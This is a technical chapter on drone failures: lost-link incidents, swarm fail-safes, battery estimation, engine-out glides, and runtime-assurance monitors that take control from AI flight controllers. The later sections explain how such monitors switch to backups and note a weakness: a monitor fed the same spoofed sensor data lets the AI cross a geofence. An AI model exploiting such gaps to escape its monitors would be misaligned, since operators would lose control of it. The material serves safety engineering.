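On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kilograms), lost its control link during a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The link failed about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter should have returned to the airfield and landed, but it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north and north-west into restricted airspace, a Navy captain says in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

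The crew regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground station, according to IEEE Spectrum. The helicopter then landed at a nearby Navy airfield, and there were no reported conflicts with other aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Register also mentions an unfortunate user action. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and planned to resume flights that September in Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010).

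The Fire Scout could still fly, and it responded once a working link returned. The fault was in its lost-link response, which is needed only after the link has failed. A second ground station saved the aircraft, so it makes sense to include a handover between stations in lost-link tests.

On 31 January 2017, a US Army RQ-7B Shadow, a 200-kilogram reconnaissance drone, lost contact with its ground station at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, shortly after take-off. It failed to return automatically, flew for more than five hours and came down in a tree in Colorado, 632 miles (1,017 kilometres) from where it started, according to Flying. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) gives the distance as 623 miles. A hiker found the drone on 9 February. By then the Army had searched the area around the base and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated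 there, according to Army Times.

A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman said the Army would look into why the aircraft had flown so far, according to CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado*. None of these accounts gives a cause.

Fortune (2017) lists the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles (124 kilometres), about an eighth of the distance it flew. Published ranges for small military drones often describe how far the radio reaches rather than how far the drone can fly on its fuel. A safety zone extending 77 miles from the base would have covered only a small part of this flight. How far a drone could travel in a fly-away depends on its fuel, its speed and the wind.

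In the third case, the US Air Force shot down its own drone. On 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries. According to an Air & Space Forces Magazine summary of leaked Pentagon documents, the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and an F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile after repeated attempts to regain control failed.

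The fighter did the job of a flight termination system, but it had to be available and reach the Reaper in time, and its pilot had to find somewhere safe to shoot the drone down. The Air Force announced an investigation board, though these accounts do not explain why the crew lost control.

Other aircraft have disappeared after losing their link. A Predator drone lost its return data link in May 2009 and never came back to base, and searchers found no crash site, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator vanished in September 2017. The Air Force's Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board concluded that the crew had lost the link and failed to re-establish it for unknown reasons. Losing the link also cuts off the data that could explain the failure. A test drone should therefore record its own data and carry a separate locator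 beacon, so that engineers can find out whether its lost-link timer started.

### Going home in peacetime and in war

In peacetime, a good lost-link response is predictable to everyone nearby. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the MITRE Corporation, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones less predictable to air traffic controllers. RTCA's *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) offers guidance on standardising these procedures for drones that fly under instrument flight rules alongside other traffic. Its developers considered every phase from taxiing to landing, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. In Britain, the military aviation regulator, the MAA, defines informed consent from air traffic services as permission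 based on a full understanding of the drone, including its lost-link procedures.

The same predictability helps an enemy. If two drones lose their links in different places and each flies straight home, their radar tracks meet at the launch site, where the operators may be. Planners can send the drones through intermediate points or to a separate recovery site, but the detour uses fuel or battery charge.

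A short timer also gives the enemy an easy defence. If ten seconds of jamming sends every drone home, the enemy can stop the attack without destroying anything. A termination system that activates when it loses its signal would help the enemy even more, because the same jamming would bring the drones down.

A drone can instead continue without a link, but how much authority this gives the software depends on the task. A reconnaissance drone that finishes a planned route and transmits its pictures later makes few new decisions. An attack drone that continues towards a building its operator selected does not choose the target, but nobody can call it off if a bus stops outside. A drone that searches for a replacement target makes a decision the operator would otherwise have made. Under Pentagon policy, an armed drone without a link must break off the engagement once it can no longer stay within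 its engagement limits.

Planners should set separate lost-link rules for flying and for using weapons. The rules might let a drone that loses its link finish crossing a jammed valley but withdraw its permission to attack after two minutes. If training and combat settings differ, a drone with its combat settings still loaded could ignore a lost link over a training area, so the crew needs to see the active settings before take-off.

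### When many drones respond at once

A response that is reasonable for one drone can be risky in a swarm, because a single disturbance can trigger it in hundreds of aircraft. Suppose 100 quadcopters lose their link and all return to the same landing pad. If each needs 30 seconds to land and clear the pad, the last will wait almost 50 minutes. If they arrive with five minutes of battery left, only about ten can land there, and the rest will fall unless they find another place to land. The drones may also collide on the way back if they all climb to the same height.

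In May 2026, many of the about 1,000 drones in a civilian light show over Sydney's Darling Harbour suddenly left formation, and almost 90 fell into the water, according to *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The article says the failure "has been blamed on radio interference", but does not cite an official finding or say whether the drones that fell were carrying out a fail-safe action.

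Independent faults are very unlikely to explain the losses. If each drone had a 1 per cent chance of failing during the show, the organisers would expect to lose about ten, and the chance of losing almost 90 would be negligible. The disturbance, or a weakness the drones shared, must have linked most of the failures, so more reliable motors would do little to prevent a similar loss.

For a military swarm, planners can assign each drone its own return height, route and landing place before take-off, and stagger the departures, so that the drones don't need to coordinate after losing radio contact. However, at height intervals of 5 metres, 100 drones fill a column almost 500 metres tall, which may extend into airspace that other aircraft are using. Small groups with separate landing areas need less height but more ground.

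If only some drones in a swarm lose their control links, they could turn back through others that are still advancing. Testers need to try this partial loss as well as a complete one. Cutting the link to one drone at a time would not reveal collisions or a queue at the landing pad. A simulation can cut hundreds of links at once, and a flight test can then repeat the most dangerous cases with a smaller group over empty ground.

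## Battery exhaustion and loss of power

A drone that has lost its link can circle, climb or fly home only while it has power. It therefore has to turn back while it still has enough energy for the journey. This requires estimates of the energy left and the energy needed to get home, and either can be wrong.

### Why remaining charge is an estimate

Software has to work out a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature, because a battery has nothing like the fuel level that a float can measure in a tank.

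Voltage falls as the battery empties, but it also dips whenever the motors work harder, an effect called voltage sag. This dip can make the battery seem emptier than it is. The simulated drone battery in *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) supplies 13.4 volts at rest when it is 30 per cent charged. If the drone climbs hard and draws 30 amperes, the battery's internal resistance of 0.031 ohms immediately lowers the voltage by about 0.9 volts, to 12.4 volts, which the same battery would supply at rest with about 11 per cent charge. The voltage falls further if the load continues, then recovers over several minutes once the load eases. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) separates the temporary dip from the fall caused by lost charge by keeping a running record of recent motor load.

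Software can also count the current that leaves the battery:

charge left = charge at the start − (∫ I dt) / Q

Here I is the current and Q is the battery's full capacity. Sag does not affect this method, but small errors add up. If the sensor reads 3 per cent too low, the estimate of remaining charge will be 2.4 percentage points too high by the time the battery has delivered 80 per cent of its charge. *An integrated method for state of charge estimation* corrects for sensor drift by adding a second estimate based on resting voltage. More advanced software predicts the voltage and corrects its charge estimate when the measured voltage differs, much as a state estimator does with position.

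These methods work well with a healthy battery. In multicopter flights, the estimates in *A Modular Energy Aware Framework for Multicopter Modeling* (2025) were off by less than 2 percentage points after five minutes, without correction from measurements. *Hardware implementation of EKF based SOC estimate for lithium-ion batteries* reports an error below 4 per cent on a small circuit driving a motor. Cold makes the estimate a little worse. The average error in *State of Charge Estimation and Evaluation of Lithium Battery* was about 1.3 percentage points at 0 °C and 0.9 at 45 °C. Cold also raises the battery's resistance, so the voltage may drop too low to run the motors while the battery still holds charge.

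Ageing can cause much larger errors. Suppose a battery that held 100 watt-hours (Wh) when new now holds 80. After the drone has used 75 Wh, software that still assumes the original capacity shows 25 per cent left, but the battery has only 5 Wh left.

A single weak cell can cause a drone to lose power. The cells in a typical pack are connected in series, so the same current flows through all of them and the weakest empties first. A four-cell pack at 13.2 volts might have four cells at 3.3 volts, or three at 3.5 and one at 2.7. A sensor that measures only the total voltage gives the same reading for both, although the second pack is close to failure.

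### The energy needed to get home

The energy a drone needs for its return is

E = P × d / v + landing + reserve

where P is the power it uses, d is the distance home and v is its speed over the ground. Suppose a drone is 6 kilometres from home, flies at 15 metres a second through the air and uses 200 watts. It has a 100 Wh battery and turns back when 25 per cent remains.

| Headwind | Ground speed | Flight time | Energy for the flight | Result with 25 Wh left |
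|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m/s | 6 min 40 s | 22 Wh | Arrives with about 3 Wh |
| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 min | 33 Wh | Comes down 1.5 km short |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 20 min | 67 Wh | Comes down almost 4 km short |

In still air, the 25 per cent warning leaves just enough energy for the drone to return home and land. The 3 Wh remaining after the return flight allow about 50 seconds for landing, with no reserve. If the charge estimate is 5 percentage points too high, the drone will not reach home even without wind.

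A tailwind on the outward flight can hide how much energy the return will need. With a tailwind of 5 metres a second, the drone covers the first 6 kilometres in five minutes and uses only 17 Wh. The operator sees 83 per cent charge on the display and may decide to continue, although the return will take twice as much energy as the outward flight.

Heavier payloads also shorten flight time. The ideal power for hovering is proportional to weight raised to the power of 1.5, so a quadcopter that takes off 25 per cent heavier needs about 40 per cent more power. If its power use rises from 200 to 280 watts, a 100 Wh battery lasts 21 minutes instead of 30.

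### Warning, return, land

Autopilots usually respond to falling battery charge in three steps. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends that the drone warn the operator at the first level, return at the second and land where it is at the third. PX4's default levels are usually 15, 7 and 5 per cent. The table applies these levels to the example drone in still air.

| Step | Charge left | Distance the drone can still fly |
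|---|---|---|
| Warn | 15% | 4.1 km |
| Return | 7% | 1.9 km |
| Land at once | 5% | 1.4 km |

These levels suit a drone that stays close to its operator, but at 6 kilometres even the warning comes too late. DeltaQuad's *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone manufacturer's manual, also gives a default warning level of 15 per cent and recommends leaving the settings unchanged. Sentera's *Critical Battery*, for a civilian drone, sets the warning at 30 per cent and the return at 20 per cent.

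ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes triggers for voltage and charge. By default, the drone responds when voltage stays below 10.5 volts for more than 10 seconds, so a brief sag does not trigger a response. Users can also select a voltage corrected for sag. The manual's suggested charge limit is 20 per cent of capacity. The default voltage would be too low for the simulated battery described earlier, which still supplies more than 11 volts at 5 per cent charge while delivering 15 amperes. A team that changes the battery without changing the threshold could lose its protection.

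PX4 can also compare the estimated flight time left with the time needed to get home, including the climb, descent, landing and a safety margin. The drone then turns back earlier when it is farther away. If there are several batteries, the software uses the one with the least time left. For a long-range drone, this rule is much better than a fixed percentage, but it depends on correct settings. For example, if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, a common type of installation has no estimate of flight time. The distance-based return then never triggers, and the drone relies only on the fixed battery levels, without any warning from PX4.

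### When the battery is not the only problem

If the link fails while the battery is low, the operator cannot overrule the drone's response, and the lost-link procedure may use energy the drone needs. At 200 watts, a ten-minute hold near home uses 33 Wh, as much as the return flight against a 5-metre-a-second headwind. Planners should include these holds when they calculate the energy reserve, or have the drone skip them when the battery is low.

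When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action. It ranks landing as more severe than returning, so a drone flying home after losing its link will land where it is once the battery reaches the emergency level. Landing immediately is sensible over an empty field but not over a lake or an enemy position.

A small energy reserve would help the drone reach a better landing place. One watt-hour moves the example drone about 270 metres in still air, so raising the emergency level from 5 to 8 per cent adds roughly 800 metres of range. Planners can also store alternative landing points, which PX4 can include in its return calculation. If a recognition model checks the landing site, every rejected approach uses energy. A strict confidence threshold that may be sensible at 30 per cent charge may be dangerous at 3 per cent, because the drone will then come down whether or not the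 site is good.

A quadcopter with an empty battery cannot glide. From 100 metres, it falls to the ground in about 4.5 seconds and hits it at 160 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A newer PX4 option for drones with parachutes therefore ends the flight when the battery reaches the emergency level, while there is still power to release the parachute.

A low battery reading may be false. According to Sentera, a badly seated battery can lose its data connection, which the autopilot treats as 1 per cent charge. The drone could then abandon its mission with an almost full battery. Comparing the reported charge with the measured voltage would catch many such errors. But if the software waits for both to be low before landing the drone, a fault in either measurement could delay a necessary landing.

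### Running batteries down on purpose

To check an energy estimate, testers have to run batteries down much further than they would risk in normal flight. In the NASA study *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, Hogge, Bole and colleagues strapped a one-third-scale electric aerobatic aircraft to a platform and ran its motors as if it were flying. In some runs, they switched on an extra electrical load partway through to imitate a fault. After each run, they let the batteries rest for about an hour and used the resting voltage to calculate how much charge was really left.

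An alarm had to sound two to three minutes before the weakest battery reached 30 per cent charge. The team chose 30 per cent because it left enough energy for two failed landing attempts. The alarm had to meet each time limit in at least 90 per cent of runs. In 36 runs, it sounded late once and early 13 times, so the system met its safety goal but not its goal of avoiding wasted flying time. The charge estimates were better, with 140 of 144 within 5 percentage points of the actual charge.

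Most of the worst alarm times came in the second year, when the batteries had lost almost 20 per cent of their original capacity, the manufacturer's limit for replacing them. The old capacity figures had become too high, so the team began requiring a new measurement after every 10 recharges. An armed force with thousands of batteries would need a simple way to do the same, or at least to record the age of each one.

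In the ground runs, the motors overheated when the team increased power to realistic levels, because they lacked the airflow of real flight. The platform also could not reproduce gusts, which had made pilots fly faster and use more energy, so Hogge and colleagues raised the airspeed in their power calculation by 9 per cent. *Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System* describes a later series of flights that tested the same kind of alarm. In half of them, the pilot remotely switched on a bank of resistors to drain extra power, without signalling this to the prediction software.

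A full test programme for a military drone would also include:

- **Cold:** leave the battery in a cold chamber until it reaches the lowest permitted temperature, then draw current in the pattern of a real flight.
- **Age:** repeat the test with batteries near the end of their permitted life.
- **Payload:** fly with the heaviest load and measure the power used in hover, climb and cruise.
- **Cell faults:** replace one healthy cell with a worn one on a test bench and check whether the software detects it. Short circuits and overheating can start a fire, so these tests belong in a protected enclosure.

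Testers should test these conditions together as well as separately. If the example drone has an aged 80 Wh battery and a payload that raises its power draw to 280 watts, flying 6 kilometres home against a 5-metre-a-second headwind takes 47 Wh, or 58 per cent of a full charge, not counting landing or any reserve.

NATO's military airworthiness rules require electric aircraft in its light fixed-wing class to have a battery that can supply the necessary voltage and current in all planned conditions. The manufacturer must submit a description and tests of the battery, but the battery clause does not prescribe a test method. Equipment whose failure could be hazardous must pass suitable environmental tests, for which NATO refers to the American military standard MIL-STD-810F and its civilian counterpart, RTCA DO-160D. These clauses come from the 2014 edition, which NATO replaced in October 2023.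 A civilian standard from the international standards body ISO (2023) covers discharge capacity, lifetime in charging cycles, low-battery alerts and the calculation of remaining charge.

### Gliding without an engine

A fuel-powered drone's engine can fail with plenty of fuel left in the tanks. If the drone has wings, it can still glide. An aircraft that travels 12 metres forward for every metre it descends can glide 36 kilometres from a height of 3,000 metres in still air. At 40 metres a second, this takes 15 minutes, and a headwind of 10 metres a second shortens the distance by 9 kilometres. NATO requires manufacturers of light drones to determine the glide distance, best speed and glide time with the engine off, and to put the glide performance in the flight manual.

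The engine often drives the generator, so if the engine fails, the battery has to power the radio and flight controls during the descent. After a Reaper's starter-generator failed over Africa, its crew turned off equipment to save the battery and headed for base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The starter-generator failed again and would not restart, and the aircraft crashed.

### The Reaper that landed in the desert

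On 31 August 2025, another Reaper was returning from a 19-hour mission in the Middle East and surrounding region when its engine stopped. The crew was flying it by satellite from Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence:

| Time after the failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The aircraft automatically tries to restart the engine |
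| 5 min 46 s | A second automatic attempt fails |
| 6 min 51 s | The crew tries a manual restart, which also fails |
| Later in the descent | The crew makes a second manual attempt, beyond what the checklist requires |
| Below 2,000 feet (610 metres) | The crew loses the link |
| Touchdown | The aircraft lands near the chosen spot and its landing gear collapses |

White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that the aircraft flew without power for nearly ten minutes. Meanwhile, the crew changed the landing site several times to find flat ground away from people. The aircraft flew close to its stall speed, and its stall protection activated twice. Nobody was hurt. The Reaper was still armed when it landed, and American forces removed sensitive equipment before destroying the wreckage. The loss came to $23.6 million.

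Investigators concluded that a wire had rubbed against the casing inside the fuel control unit. This probably sent a voltage to the fuel shutoff valve and closed it. The manufacturer reproduced the fuel flow pattern in a laboratory by suddenly closing such a valve. If the valve stayed closed, no restart could have worked, even if the crew followed the checklist perfectly.

Technicians had installed the engine three days earlier, and it had passed its ground runs. Nobody had told the crew about the new engine. Most types of aircraft need a check flight after an engine change, but the Reaper does not. A check flight would have been a reasonable precaution, but it might not have revealed this fault, because the aircraft flew normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes before the failure, far longer than a typical check flight. Opening the fuel control unit to inspect the wire might have worked better,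 but the standard inspection did not include removing the unit's top cover.

An AI-enabled drone that lost its engine and its link together would have to stop trying to restart the engine, choose a landing site within gliding range, and keep enough speed to reach it. The crew of this Reaper did most of that work, but even with a working satellite link, the aircraft had to fly the last part of its descent without them.

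How much a drone can do after losing power depends on its height. In November 2023, a Reaper lost power just after take-off and hit the ground about 30 seconds later, according to the US Air Force. The US Air Force found that another aircraft stayed up for more than 22 minutes after its engine stopped responding to the throttle, then came down in the sea. Testers should therefore stop the simulated engine at several heights, including some too low for a restart.

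Practising forced landings with a real aircraft is itself risky. In February 2016, a Reaper crashed in Afghanistan during a simulated engine-out approach after its pilot set the power too low and lost track of the aircraft's height and approach path, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Caused Reaper Crash*.

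## Onboard monitors that take over from the AI

An AI controller can give a dangerous command even when every sensor works, the link is up and the battery is full. For example, a learned model that chooses manoeuvres might steer the drone towards a hillside because nothing in its training resembled the valley the drone is flying through, and testers cannot try every valley in advance.

Runtime assurance lets a team use a complex controller without first proving that it is safe. A simple monitor checks the controller during flight and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

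### The four parts

Suppose a quadcopter has to stay inside a fenced area. The AI controller sends a command, such as "fly north at 20 metres a second". The monitor compares the aircraft's position and speed with the limits. If the command is safe, the switch passes it on to the flight controller. If not, the switch replaces it with a command from the backup, a short piece of conventional code that makes the aircraft brake and hover.

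Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need full verification. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that verifying these parts does not get harder as the AI grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change the AI. This helps when a drone receives new software every week. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the AI flew at the fence every ten seconds, the backup would keep the drone safe, but the drone could not do its job.

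The backup should have a different design from the AI, because a second copy would make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs.

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can state precisely, such as a height, a speed or a distance from another aircraft. It could also block a weapon from firing outside the area and time that a commander has set. But engineers have no comparably simple test for whether the vehicle in the camera image is an army lorry or a school bus, so runtime assurance is much less effective against recognition errors.

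### From Simplex to the Pentagon's "wrapper"

The idea is older than the current interest in AI. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term "simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001 Sha applied it to aerospace and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". By 2013, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) were calling it run time assurance.

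The standards body ASTM published its first standard on the method, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan's co-authors include the chair of the group that revised it, and their paper describes three rules from the draft:

- The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the AI's task would normally require. If a failure in that task could destroy the aircraft, all three need the most rigorous checks.
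- At every point where the AI is allowed to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If the backup can only brake reliably below 25 metres a second, the team has to build a better backup or keep the AI below that speed.
- Data from unverified sources must pass through an "input manager", which checks it for consistency before the monitor uses it.

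The drafters also discussed requiring the monitor to check that the backup is available and working before it switches, but left this out because they thought it too prescriptive. The loss of the Watchkeeper WK043, whose backup computer had power but was still in standby, is a good argument for including the requirement.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets developers use parts they could not certify in the usual way, such as a car component whose source code is unavailable. It is also meant to reduce the paperwork for upgrading the AI after certification. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

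The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy under test, with authority to intervene and bring the system to a fail-safe condition. The guidebook presents the method mainly as a way to run riskier tests, since a bad decision by the AI is then less likely to destroy the test aircraft. The wrapper adds computing load and more software to verify. Defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time are also a significant challenge, according to the guidebook.

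### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes can prevent the collision. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the aircraft can continue to stay within its limits.

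For a quadcopter flying straight at a fence, the edge of the safe set is its stopping distance:

d = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the fence, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking deceleration and e is the largest possible position error. At 20 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking. The switch must therefore come at least 50 metres from the fence, or 80 metres if the position may be wrong by 30 metres.

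| Speed | Switch distance, exact position | Switch distance, position uncertain by 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 135 m |

A drone's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a fixed margin would be larger than necessary at low speed and dangerously small at high speed.

A winged aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. A small drone at 20 metres a second, banked at 45 degrees, needs about 41 metres to turn parallel to a fence straight ahead. A jet at 250 metres a second, banked at 60 degrees, needs about 3.7 kilometres, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

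The monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position several times a second, since no short formula covers an aircraft that is climbing, turning and avoiding hills at once. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) builds each candidate plan in two parts: the aircraft follows its intended path until a chosen time, then switches to the backup. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a hover or a holding circle, the AI can keep control. Otherwise the backup takes over.

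These predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. Hovering or flying in a holding circle is also safe only while the battery or fuel lasts, so the monitor's limits need to include how much is left.

### Switching or correcting continuously

A switch is easy to understand and verify, but it acts abruptly. If control returns to the AI as soon as the drone is back inside the safe set, the AI may head straight for the fence again, causing control to alternate rapidly between the AI and the backup. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the drone being 100 metres from the fence.

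The alternative is to adjust the AI's commands gradually as the aircraft approaches a limit. Control barrier functions are a common way to do this. The designer defines a safety margin h, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and the software only allows commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the closer the aircraft is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the software usually picks the one closest to what the AI requested.

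In the simplest version, h is the distance to the fence. If α is 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at up to 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres away, 10 at 50 metres and 2 at 10 metres. It never has to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. But this filter starts slowing the drone at 100 metres, even with no allowance for delay, while the switch need not act until 50 metres. Raising α to 0.5 would delay the correction until 40 metres, but the drone would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice what it can manage. A margin that includes the stopping distance avoids much of this trade-off, though it is harder to calculate for a complicated aircraft.

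Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a blend that needs less computation:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the predicted backup path has a wide safety margin and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. If the designer sets λ to 0.5 at a margin of 100 metres, the exponential formula the researchers chose makes it 0.25 at 200 metres and about 0.71 at 50. To enforce several limits together, the software uses the smallest margin.

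### The ground-collision system on fighters

The best-documented monitor of this kind in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in late 2014. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a recovery would still clear the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

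In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. That percentage is a design estimate based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one series of flight tests before the system entered service included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or roughly one every five minutes.

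The developers worried at least as much about false activations. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot and to prevent collisions. To find out what counts as interference, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

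Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. One pilot in the wider research thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Lockheed Martin's tally of saves has no matching count of false activations, so it does not show how well the system has avoided them in service.

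Overriding a monitor can be dangerous too. The test team on an early version of one monitor at first let pilots override it at any time. Mark Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recalled that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height. Drone designers need to decide whether a remote operator, who sees the aircraft's position with some delay, should be able to interrupt a recovery.

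Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work in a fast aircraft near the ground. It is weaker evidence that they would work with an AI controller, because a pilot rarely flies at a hillside on purpose, but a learned controller with a flaw in its training might do so on every flight. The monitor would then have to intervene far more often.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

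The US Air Force tests learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents flew it in 12 test flights against simulated opponents. The aircraft's safety trip system disengages the controller under test at preset limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called this system key to the pace of the work. Engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

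In 2023 the X-62A flew against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

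That record is impressive, but it covers only the pilots' switch. Kohler does not report how often the automatic safety trips intervened, so the AI may have flown well throughout, or the trips may have caught some of its mistakes. Because the aircraft has several layers of protection, it is also a poor guide to how well one monitor would work alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a formation flight under neural-network control. The setup relied on a dedicated collision monitor, the test aircraft's own safety trips as a second switch, and a pilot ready to take over, whom an uncrewed drone would not have.

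Researchers have also tried continuous correction on the X-62A, first in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a filter corrected the commands of a neural network that had learned to fly by trial and error. After tuning, the filter kept a detailed model of the aircraft within its limits.

Singletary and colleagues then flew their blended filter on the real aircraft in September 2024. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break the limits, which tests the monitor harder than a well-behaved AI would. In one test, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (5,700 and 6,900 metres). In others, it had to stop the jet from crossing a geofence, sometimes while also enforcing height and g-force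 limits.

The filter completed all 14 test points, and the jet stayed within its height limits and behind the geofence. The results also revealed some weaknesses:

- The measured g-force went past its limits by fractions of a g. The software had limited the command rather than the force itself, and the real controls responded less simply than the model assumed. An extra margin would have fixed this.
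- When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum height, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.
- The filter began to act well before the jet reached the minimum height, which gave the pilot less room than necessary.

The model also left out wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so testers still have to find out how much the real aircraft's behaviour differs from the model's. In earlier tests, the same kind of filter brought a quadcopter to a stop from more than 100 kilometres an hour without letting it cross a geofence.

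The X-62A's AI agents flew with live sensor data in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, using an infrared sensor. Infrared data are noisier than the simulated target positions used in earlier tests, so these flights were closer to combat conditions. The X-62A still carried a safety pilot, as it does on all its test flights, according to New Atlas. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but gives no results.

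### When the monitor uses the same failed sensor

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor may rely on the same faulty data as the system it checks, as Watchkeeper WK042's stall protection did. If the monitor and the AI use the same spoofed position, the monitor will let the AI fly the drone across the fence, just as an ordinary geofence would.

Auto GCAS is also vulnerable because it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. Its designers therefore required it not to start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. Without this rule, a faulty inertial unit could make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The rule is sensible in a fighter, where the pilot can still fly, but in a drone with no radio link it would leave the AI in sole control just when its data are least reliable.

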